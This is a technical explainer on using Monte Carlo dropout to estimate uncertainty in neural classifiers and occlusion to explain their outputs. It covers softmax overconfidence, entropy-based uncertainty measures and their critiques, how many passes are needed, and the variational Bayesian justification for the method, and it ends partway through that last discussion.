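# Monte Carlo dropout and occlusion: how they explain neural classifier outputs, and how far they can be trusted

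## What do uncertainty and importance mean for a classifier's output?

Monte Carlo dropout and occlusion are methods for examining the output of a neural network classifier, which assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, switching off random internal units each time, and uses the disagreement between the runs as a measure of uncertainty. Occlusion covers parts of the input and uses the change in the output as a measure of how much each part matters. Both methods work on a trained network without changing its weights.

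### From input to probability

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for every input, one per class. These numbers are the logits, and one run of an input through the network to get them is a forward pass. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe such a score as the amount of evidence for or against a class. Logits can take any value, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

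$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a network gives the classes cat, dog and fox the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Their sum is 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Doubling the logits to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 widens the gaps and raises the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to 0.86, although the order of the classes stays the same.

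A network can give "cat" a probability of 0.86 without having good grounds for it. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, the paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout, call it a common error to assume otherwise. They sketch an idealised problem with two classes and training data in only one stretch of the input axis. The data tightly constrain the function within that stretch. Outside it, the fitted curve continues in the same direction, and at a point far from the data it is so high that the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. That output reflects only one curve, although many others would fit the training data equally well and take different values at that point.

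In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the idea in this sketch for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the top probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part.

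The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled up indefinitely, so the evidence for images is empirical. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's highest class probability averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. It still averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.83 on blurred noise.

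Softmax probabilities can still give some warning that an input is unfamiliar. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) tests how well they separate familiar inputs from out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one; guessing scores 50%. Plain softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures, and specialized methods typically added only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues' explanation is that a deep network's late layers respond to features that tell the training classes apart, and an unfamiliar image seldom contains those features in the usual combination, so its logits tend to lie closer together. They argue that this is why intuitions from low-dimensional pictures are misleading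 for deep image networks.

The two findings are more compatible than they seem. In the house-number test of Hein and colleagues, the AUROC was 85%, well within that range, yet a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. So a low probability is a reason for caution, but a high one is weak evidence that the network can handle that kind of input.

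### Dropout as a training technique

Dropout had nothing to do with uncertainty at first. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 against overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. At every training step, chance decides for each unit whether it stays active or outputs zero. For one layer with input $\mathbf{x}$, weights $\mathbf{W}$ and activation function $f$, the output is

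$$\mathbf{y} = f(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}) \circ \mathbf{m}, \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The random pattern $\mathbf{m}$ is the dropout mask, $p$ is the keep probability and $1-p$ is the dropout rate. (Conventions differ. Labach and colleagues write $p$ for the dropout rate and Gal and Ghahramani for the keep probability, so anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check which one is in use.) The original paper recommended a dropout rate of 0.5 for hidden layers and 0.2 for the input layer; the output layer keeps all its units. Since any unit may be missing at any step, training discourages units from becoming useful only in combination with particular others, and Hinton and colleagues credited the better performance on new data to this.

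After training, practitioners normally switch dropout off and use the whole network, multiplying each unit's output by its keep probability $p$. This matches the average output the next layer received from that unit during training. For example, a unit that outputs 4 when active and has a keep probability of 0.5 contributed 2 on average during training, and the scaled output is also $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Many implementations instead divide outputs by $p$ during training and don't rescale them afterwards, which has the same effect.

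Switching dropout off makes the output repeatable and saves computation. A layer of $N$ units has $2^N$ possible dropout masks, so ten units give 1,024 thinned networks. One pass through the full, rescaled network takes the place of averaging over all of them. According to Labach and colleagues, it equals their geometric mean for a network with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, and approximates it for deeper networks. But a single pass loses the spread of the thinned networks' outputs. If half of them predicted "cat" and half predicted "dog", it would return one set of probabilities without showing which masks led to which answer. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at prediction time to recover that spread.

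### Doubting a prediction and explaining it

Samek and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from clinical data that a patient is healthy. A doctor might want to know how likely the prediction is to be wrong, and whether it rests on relevant clinical information or on something that happened to correlate with health in the training data. Samek and colleagues list the ability to assess the confidence of a prediction among the things a system needs besides accuracy, and they treat explanation as a field of its own.

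A prediction can have low uncertainty but depend on an irrelevant part of the input, or have high uncertainty but depend on a relevant part. For example, a network might be trained to classify X-rays on data in which one hospital supplied most of the healthy cases and printed a tag in the corner of each scan. For a new scan with the tag, the probability of "healthy" may be high and the thinned networks may all agree, because the tag was an excellent predictor in the training data. An uncertainty score would not reveal this problem, because it is a single number for the whole prediction and doesn't identify the reason for it. An importance map, which scores each part of the input for one class, would show a high score in the corner.

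If a digit classifier labels a picture of a shoe "7", an importance map might highlight the edge of the sole. The map could accurately show what the output depends on even though the prediction is wrong. It is computed without the correct label, so it cannot show on its own whether the prediction is right. A person looking at the map may well conclude that something has gone wrong, but only by using what they know about shoes and digits.

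An uncertainty estimate can give people a reason to doubt a prediction, but it doesn't show why the classifier made it. Thuy and Benoit (2023), in *Explainability Through Uncertainty*, nevertheless count uncertainty estimation as a kind of explanation, because it helps people decide when to trust a model and when to pass a case to a human expert. It is useful for that, and knowing the source of the uncertainty also helps, since ambiguous data and an inadequate model call for different remedies. Thuy and Benoit also describe uncertainty as complementary to other explanation techniques.

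### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, and Pearce and colleagues illustrate both with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a stroke that lies between a "1" and a "7", and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, as when the network is given a picture of clothing, and more data could reduce it. Softmax probabilities can express aleatoric uncertainty, since a network can learn to output 0.5 and 0.5 where two classes overlap, but ordinary training doesn't teach the network what to output for a shirt.

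Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the model takes as its input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a tablet that recorded the pen's movement might show whether the writer meant a 1 or a 7. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until somebody knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result.

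Epistemic uncertainty can be defined as the kind that more data could reduce only if "more data" includes data of a different kind from the training examples. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two sorts of input. All training examples are of the first sort, and their labels are fair coin flips. Every input of the second sort has the same label, fixed in advance by one hidden coin flip. No number of examples of the first sort reveals anything about that label, so a full bit of uncertainty remains, and the field's standard measure classes all of it as epistemic. One example of the second sort removes it. The clothing picture is a milder case: another million handwritten digits would probably do little to reduce a network's uncertainty about a shirt.

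### Three meanings of "reliable"

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Thuy and Benoit report that neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply. Figures from Hein and colleagues allow a rough check. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.949 and was right on 91.1% of test images, a gap of about 4 points. The gap was about 7 points on CIFAR-100 (0.751 against 68.0%), and there was none on MNIST. These averages can hide errors that cancel out. More importantly, a network that is well calibrated on one kind of data may not be on another. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.80 on the house numbers, where none of its classes was correct. A classifier can also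 be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.10.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to keep it apart from other virtues and to treat it as a matter of degree. It is most easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. In the X-ray example, a map that highlighted the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition, which requires the importance scores to predict, within a set tolerance, what happens to the output when someone changes the input. The changes must also be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. No single test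 settles whether an explanation is faithful, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

An explanation is stable if it changes little under changes that should not matter, such as slight noise in the input. Many methods lack this stability. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) cites a series of studies in which tiny perturbations of an input produced substantially different explanations. Some researchers use "reliability" to mean stability alone. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) score an explanation as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is its average change under small disturbances. They say this index should complement tests of faithfulness.

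It cannot replace them because an explanation can be perfectly stable and still unfaithful. For example, covering the top left quarter of an image might lower the network's probability for "cat" from 0.9 to 0.3, while covering any other quarter leaves it at 0.9. A faithful map gives the quarters 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) discusses a method that gives every part of every image the same score, which here would be 0.25 per quarter. Neither noise in the image nor retraining the network changes this map, so its $\Delta$ is zero and its stability score is 1, the maximum. Yet the map gives importance to three quarters that have none.

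Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained networks on simulated jet-engine data to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left. They compared importance maps from occlusion, integrated gradients (which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input value along a path from a blank input) and the attention weights inside a Transformer network. Adding 5% noise to the input barely changed each map's ranking of inputs, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. Setting the top-ranked 20% of input values to zero moved the predicted lifetime by about 35 cycles for the first two maps, but by only 13 for the attention map. However, the attention map came from a different network from the other two, and that network may simply react less to deleted values. The comparison also covers only 40 engines and a numerical prediction instead of a class. Still, the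 maps were about equally stable under noise despite the large difference in the deletion test.

A map's stability also depends on what changes. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the rank correlation between the two networks' maps was only 0.56 for occlusion and 0.63 for integrated gradients. This low agreement is not necessarily a fault of the explanation. If two features carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the first and another on the second, so faithful maps of the two networks have to differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that under perfect symmetry, a ranking that never changes can match the networks' own rankings at most half the time. Stability and faithfulness conflict less when the network stays the same and only its input changes slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that averaging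 a map over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no less faithful.

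## How do repeated passes with dropout give an uncertainty estimate?

Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of the passes to get a prediction and uses the differences between them to calculate an uncertainty score. Several scores are common, and they can rank the same two inputs differently.

### The procedure

To apply the method to one input, a practitioner takes these steps:

1. Put the trained network into prediction mode, then switch dropout alone back on.
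2. Draw a random dropout mask for every dropout layer, run the input through the network and record the softmax probabilities.
3. Repeat step 2 with fresh masks until there are $T$ probability vectors.
4. Average the vectors to get the prediction.
5. Measure how much the vectors differ from one another.

If $P_{t,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ in pass $t$, the average is

$$\bar P_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{t,k}$$

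In each pass, dropout works as it does in training, so its original form needs no multiplication by the keep probability.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong, because many software libraries have one switch that puts the whole network into training mode. That switch also affects batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through it. In prediction mode, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training. In training mode, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the result for one image depends on the other images processed with it. The worst case is a batch of $T$ copies of one image. If batch normalisation follows a fully connected layer that comes before any dropout, that layer's values are identical for all copies, so subtracting the batch mean leaves zeros whatever the image shows. Random changes to the input, such as cropping and flipping, should also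 be off, since they add variation unrelated to dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani's theory assumes dropout before every weight layer, but convolutional image classifiers have usually had it only around the fully connected layers at the end. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) applies the method to two networks, including GoogLeNet, which has dropout just before its final fully connected layer. With that arrangement, every pass extracts the same features from the image. The spread across passes can therefore only reflect variation in how the last layer uses those features, not uncertainty about the features themselves.

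Designers avoided dropout after convolutions partly because it seemed to hurt accuracy. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, traced this to how people made predictions after training. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with dropout after every layer that has weights. A single pass through the rescaled network did very badly on both datasets. Averaging 50 passes with dropout on gave the same trained network a lower error than versions with dropout only at the end or none at all. So in some architectures, a single pass can be a poor substitute for the average even when only the prediction matters.

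Some networks have no dropout layers. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) added them to EfficientNet, another image classifier, before each activation function, with a dropout rate of 0.2, and trained the networks from scratch. Adding dropout to a network already trained without it is more doubtful. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* that the method's theoretical justification doesn't carry over directly to language models trained without dropout.

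The method takes $T$ times as much computation at prediction time, but not necessarily $T$ times as long. Gal and Ghahramani recommend filling a batch with copies of the input, since the software draws a separate dropout mask for each copy and processes the copies in parallel. If the first dropout layer comes late in the network, the layers before it need to run only once. Kim and colleagues use this shortcut in a related method that randomly masks parts of a single layer in a language model. They store the output of the earlier layers and repeat only the rest.

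### The rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the procedure on 12 images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. The classifier was LeNet, trained on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last fully connected layer. They ran each image through the network 100 times and plotted the logits and probabilities from every pass for the highest-scoring digits. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

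For the upright 1, the logits for "1" were well above those for the other digits, so changing the dropout mask made little difference. For the images classified as 5, the ranges of the logits overlapped. Softmax magnified this overlap, so the probability of a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the mask. A single pass might have returned "5" with a probability close to 1. Gal and Ghahramani argue that it would be unreasonable to accept "5" for these images and that a human annotator should label them.

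The experiment shows that the spread can reveal uncertainty that a single softmax output does not show, but it is only an illustration with one digit and one network. All 12 images show a 1, and the network misclassified seven of them, two as 5 and five as 7. Gal and Ghahramani point out extreme uncertainty only for the two classified as 5. A system that relied on the spread to catch errors would also need it to be high for the five classified as 7.

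### Measures of spread

A plot of 100 passes is informative for one image but impractical for thousands, so users reduce the spread to a number. The simplest choice is the variance of one class's probability across passes:

$$s_k^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(P_{t,k}-\bar P_k\right)^2$$

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which has the same units as the probability. For example, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) reports the mean as the class probability and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. With more than two classes, each class has its own variance, so users have to choose one class or combine the variances.

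The variation ratio ignores the probabilities and counts votes. Each pass votes for its top class, and if $n_{\text{top}}$ passes vote for the most popular one, then

$$v = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{top}}}{T}$$

A ratio of 0 means that all passes chose the same class.

The remaining measures use entropy, which is lowest when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

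$$H(\bar P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar P_k\log_2 \bar P_k$$

Expected entropy reverses the order, taking the entropy of each pass first and then averaging: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(P_t)$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(P_t)$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. Many programs use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 for the same entropy. Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of the single passes from their mean, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all passes give the same probabilities.

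Suppose there are two classes and four passes. Input A gets class-1 probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and input B gets 0.99, 0.01, 0.98 and 0.02. Both average 0.5, so both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit. For A, each pass also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$. For B, the passes have entropies of 0.081, 0.081, 0.141 and 0.141 bits, which average 0.11, so the mutual information is $1 - 0.11 = 0.89$ bits.

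| Measure | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of class 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.235 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.485 |
| Variation ratio | 0 (if ties always go to the same class) | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.11 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.89 bits |

The mean and the predictive entropy do not distinguish A from B. The variation ratio does, but it is unreliable when the two classes are nearly tied. Passes of 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 have a ratio of 0.5, the same as B, although their mutual information is only 0.0003 bits.

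### Ambiguous or unknown?

On the usual interpretation, expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Input A is ambiguous because every thinned network gives both classes the same probability, as it might for a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7. Input B is unfamiliar to the model. Each thinned network gives nearly all the probability to one class, but different networks favor different classes, which suggests that the training data did not determine the class. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for choosing which examples to label, deciding when to withhold a prediction and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

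Someone with money to label one more example would choose B, because a label there would contradict about half of the thinned networks, while a label for A would not distinguish between them. But both inputs might still go to a human, since the averaged prediction is 50/50 for both.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic but dispute the interpretation. They check the entropy measures against properties that a measure of each kind of uncertainty should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which for two classes is commonly represented by treating every class-1 probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits and expected entropy is 0.72 bits, so most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric despite the complete ignorance.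 Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the passes give a probability of exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1. Input B is close to this case. But this isn't complete ignorance, because only two probabilities remain plausible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

They also require that epistemic uncertainty stay the same if all the probabilities shift by the same amount. Mutual information doesn't meet this requirement either. It is 0.04 bits if the class-1 probability is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, but rises to 0.07 bits if that range shifts up by 0.3, to between 0.6 and 1.

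Mutual information appears to satisfy the rule that epistemic uncertainty should not fall when the probabilities spread out around the same mean. Spreading them out leaves the mean, and so the predictive entropy, unchanged. Because entropy is concave, the expected entropy can only fall or stay the same, so the mutual information can only rise or stay the same, as in the move from A to B. Wimmer and colleagues make the opposite formal claim, that mutual information can violate the rule, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats it. But the example that Wimmer and colleagues give compares two distributions with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

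*An Isotropic Approach* prefers to split the variance, class by class:

$$\bar P_k(1-\bar P_k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{t,k}(1-P_{t,k}) + s_k^2$$

The left side is the total, the average on the right is the aleatoric part and $s_k^2$ is the epistemic part. For B, this gives $0.25 = 0.015 + 0.235$, so the conclusion is much the same as with the entropies. The variance doesn't change when all probabilities shift together, so it meets that requirement. *An Isotropic Approach* also describes it as free of the other violations, but complete ignorance is still a problem because the variance is only 0.083 if all probabilities are equally plausible, compared with 0.25 if half are 0 and half are 1. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, says that variance and mutual information match only loosely when the predictions are close to bell-shaped with a roughly constant variance, and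 can diverge otherwise.

Wimmer and colleagues raise a deeper objection about the aleatoric part. They point out that expected entropy is only the model's current estimate of the noise in the data, which depends on what the model has learned so far and can be too high or too low. They also show that "total equals aleatoric plus epistemic" can't hold for ideal measures. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the data are noisy.

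In their experiments, they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The noise in the images does not depend on how many the network has seen, so under an additive split the aleatoric estimate should approach its true value from below. Instead, it started high and fell in three of four cases. When they shrank the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. These tests used deep ensembles and another method of sampling networks, not dropout, and the results differed between the two. They are therefore evidence about how the measures behave in general, but the effect could be larger or smaller with dropout.

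Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain the problem as one of estimation. People usually want to know how uncertain the model would remain after unlimited further data, and how much of its present uncertainty would disappear. Expected entropy and mutual information only estimate these two quantities, and the estimates can be very inaccurate. In Young's coin-flip case, for example, a full bit counts as epistemic even though no number of familiar examples removes it. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* goes further, arguing that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other.

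In partial reply, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that a measure of uncertainty follows from the decision at hand, once someone has specified the penalty for a wrong answer. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, the right measure is entropy. This answers the complaint that A and B have the same total uncertainty, because the best forecast is 0.5 in both cases and its expected loss is 1 bit. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the split itself from the same loss. In the example, if one of B's four passes were right and we knew which one, using its probabilities would reduce the expected loss from 1 bit to 0.11 bits. The mutual information, 0.89 bits, is the extra expected loss from not knowing which pass is right.

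That gives both terms a clear meaning, but only relative to the set of passes. It assumes that one of the thinned networks has the right probabilities, and the calculation doesn't test this. For an unfamiliar input, all of them could give 0.5, which would look like A, or 0.99, which would look like a safe prediction. The defence is stronger when the aim is to choose which examples to label. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, mutual information is best understood there as an approximate measure of how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters. That is useful even if it is a poor guide to how much uncertainty will remain in the long run. A high mutual information can therefore reasonably be read as a sign that the passes conflict, but a low value doesn't establish that the remaining uncertainty comes from the data.

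### How many passes?

The average over $T$ passes varies from one run of the procedure to the next, because each run draws different dropout masks. If the probabilities from single passes have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For a spread of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.063 at $T = 10$ and 0.02 at $T = 100$. Halving it takes four times as many passes. The standard error only describes how precisely the average is known. The spread, which this method treats as the model's uncertainty, stays at about 0.2 however many passes there are.

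The precision needed depends on the use. If the average is 0.55, a standard error of 0.063 means that another ten passes could easily put it below 0.5 and change the predicted class. With the same standard error, an average of 0.95 would stay above 0.5. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves for a problem with a numerical output, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty. In their work on convolutional networks, they varied $T$ from 1 to 100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its error with a single rescaled pass was 7.95%. Averaging gave a clearly lower error within 20 passes, and the error settled at 7.71% by 100. The same approach did not improve results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

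A $T$ large enough for accuracy may still be too small for mutual information, which comes out too low on average when there are few passes. Christensen and colleagues explain that this happens because the formula compares each pass with the average of those same passes, which is closer to them than the long-run average would be. Suppose each pass gives class 1 a probability of either 0 or 1, with equal chance, so that the true mutual information is 1 bit. With two passes, half of all runs produce identical answers and an estimate of 0 bits, and the other half produce an estimate of 1 bit, so the expected value is 0.5 bits. It rises to 0.78 bits for four passes, 0.92 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Values from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same $T$.

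The jackknife, a general statistical correction, can reduce this bias without any extra passes. It recomputes the mutual information with each pass left out in turn. If $I_{-i}$ is the value without pass $i$, the corrected estimate is

$$I_{\text{JK}} = T\,I - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} I_{-i}$$

In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the average uncorrected value kept rising as the number of predictions per input grew, while the average corrected value stayed mostly flat. They warn that the correction can fail if there are few predictions and these are close to 0 or 1. It fails for input B, whose corrected mutual information is 1.12 bits, above the maximum of 1 bit for two classes.

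A small $T$ also limits how much of the predictive entropy can be epistemic. Suppose three of four passes give class 1 a probability of 1 and the fourth gives 0.9. The average is 0.975 and the predictive entropy is 0.17 bits, of which 0.05 are mutual information (the epistemic part) and 0.12 are expected entropy (the aleatoric part). Christensen and colleagues prove for two classes that no other set of four passes with the same predictive entropy has a larger epistemic part. So with four passes and this level of confidence, the aleatoric part must be larger, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. With 100 passes, the limit almost disappears. For example, 97 passes of 1, two of 0 and one of 0.5 have the same average, but 0.16 of the 0.17 bits are mutual information.

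This matters most for large networks, because they tend to make very confident predictions. Christensen and colleagues trained EfficientNets with between 4 million and 41 million parameters and estimated uncertainty with deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. When they left three classes out of the training data and used the scores to detect images from those classes, the aleatoric score often did better than the epistemic one, contrary to the usual interpretation. They regard the limit at small $T$ as one of several causes of the falling share, so more passes would probably help but not remove the problem.

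More passes also can't correct a mistake that the thinned networks share. As $T$ grows, the average approaches the mean over all possible dropout masks, which depends on the trained network and its dropout rate. If a network gives a picture of a dog an average probability of 0.9 for "cat", with a spread of 0.02, increasing the number of passes from ten to a thousand reduces the standard error from 0.006 to 0.0006, but the classification is still wrong. Something similar may happen particularly with unfamiliar inputs. In tests on synthetic data by Grefsrud and colleagues, none of the neural-network methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, consistently gave higher uncertainty where training data were lacking.

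## Is the spread between dropout passes a Bayesian uncertainty?

Extra passes give a more precise measurement of the spread that dropout masks produce, but they don't justify calling it uncertainty. To justify the term, Gal and Ghahramani argued that ordinary dropout training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, so the thinned networks are samples from a distribution over plausible models. Their derivation largely works as a description of dropout training, but it doesn't guarantee that the spread is the right size. With a fixed dropout rate, the spread doesn't necessarily shrink as the training data grow.

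### The posterior over weights

Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights. Bayesian inference instead works with a probability distribution over all possible settings. It begins with a prior $p(\omega)$, which says how plausible each setting $\omega$ is before any data arrive. The training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ then turn the prior into a posterior:

$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, p(\omega)$$

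A setting has a high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed labels likely. The prediction for a new input $x^*$ averages over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega$$

The plausible settings give the same output for $x^*$ when the training data determine what it should be, and different outputs when they don't. This variation is the epistemic uncertainty that Monte Carlo dropout is supposed to estimate.

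Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$, chosen from a fixed family to have the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. The posterior itself is unknown, but minimising the following quantity has the same result and requires only the prior and the data:

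$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The integral penalises a $q$ that puts high probability on settings that fit the labels poorly, and the KL term penalises a $q$ that is far from the prior.

### Dropout as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani choose a family for $q$ that turns this objective into the usual dropout loss. Leaving out the bias terms, the argument for a classifier goes as follows:

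1. For each layer $i$, take a matrix of adjustable numbers $\mathbf{M}_i$ and multiply each column by a random $z$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The result is the weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_i$. Column $j$ holds the weights that carry the output of unit $j$ to the next layer, so a zero column has the same effect as dropping unit $j$. One draw from $q$ is therefore one thinned network.
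2. Write the integral as a sum over the $N$ training examples and estimate each part with a single draw from $q$. Dropout training already does this when it uses a fresh dropout mask for each example.
3. Give the weights a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance $1/l^2$. The KL term is then approximately $\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|\mathbf{M}_i\|^2$ per layer, plus a constant.
4. Divide everything by $N$:

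$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n) + \sum_i \frac{p\,l^2}{2N}\|\mathbf{M}_i\|^2$$

The left part is the ordinary classification loss with dropout on, where $\hat\omega_n$ is the thinned network for example $n$. The right part is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. So training a network with dropout and suitable weight decay already fits $q$. Replacing the posterior with $q$ in the prediction integral and estimating that integral with $T$ draws gives the average over passes that Monte Carlo dropout uses.

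For a numerical output, the derivation also gives a variance. If pass $t$ outputs $\hat y_t$ and the passes average $\bar y$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \bar y^{\,2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The spread between passes is only one part of this variance, and $1/\tau$ stands for noise in the data. With $p = 0.5$, $l = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 1,000 examples, $\tau$ is 2.5 and the noise variance is 0.4. With 10,000 examples and the same $\lambda$, the formula gives a noise variance of 4, which makes no sense if the data are equally noisy. The weight decay has to fall as the dataset grows. A classifier needs no separate noise term, because its softmax probabilities already express noise in the labels.

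Gal and Ghahramani approximate a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution on functions instead of weights. Their approximation has finitely many hidden units, so its unknowns are weight matrices like those of a neural network.

### What the derivation assumes

The match with dropout training requires dropout before every weight layer, a Gaussian prior, and weight decay of the strength in step 4. The family for $q$ also assumes that units are dropped independently of one another. A practitioner could in principle check or accept these choices, but the approximation in step 3 is more delicate.

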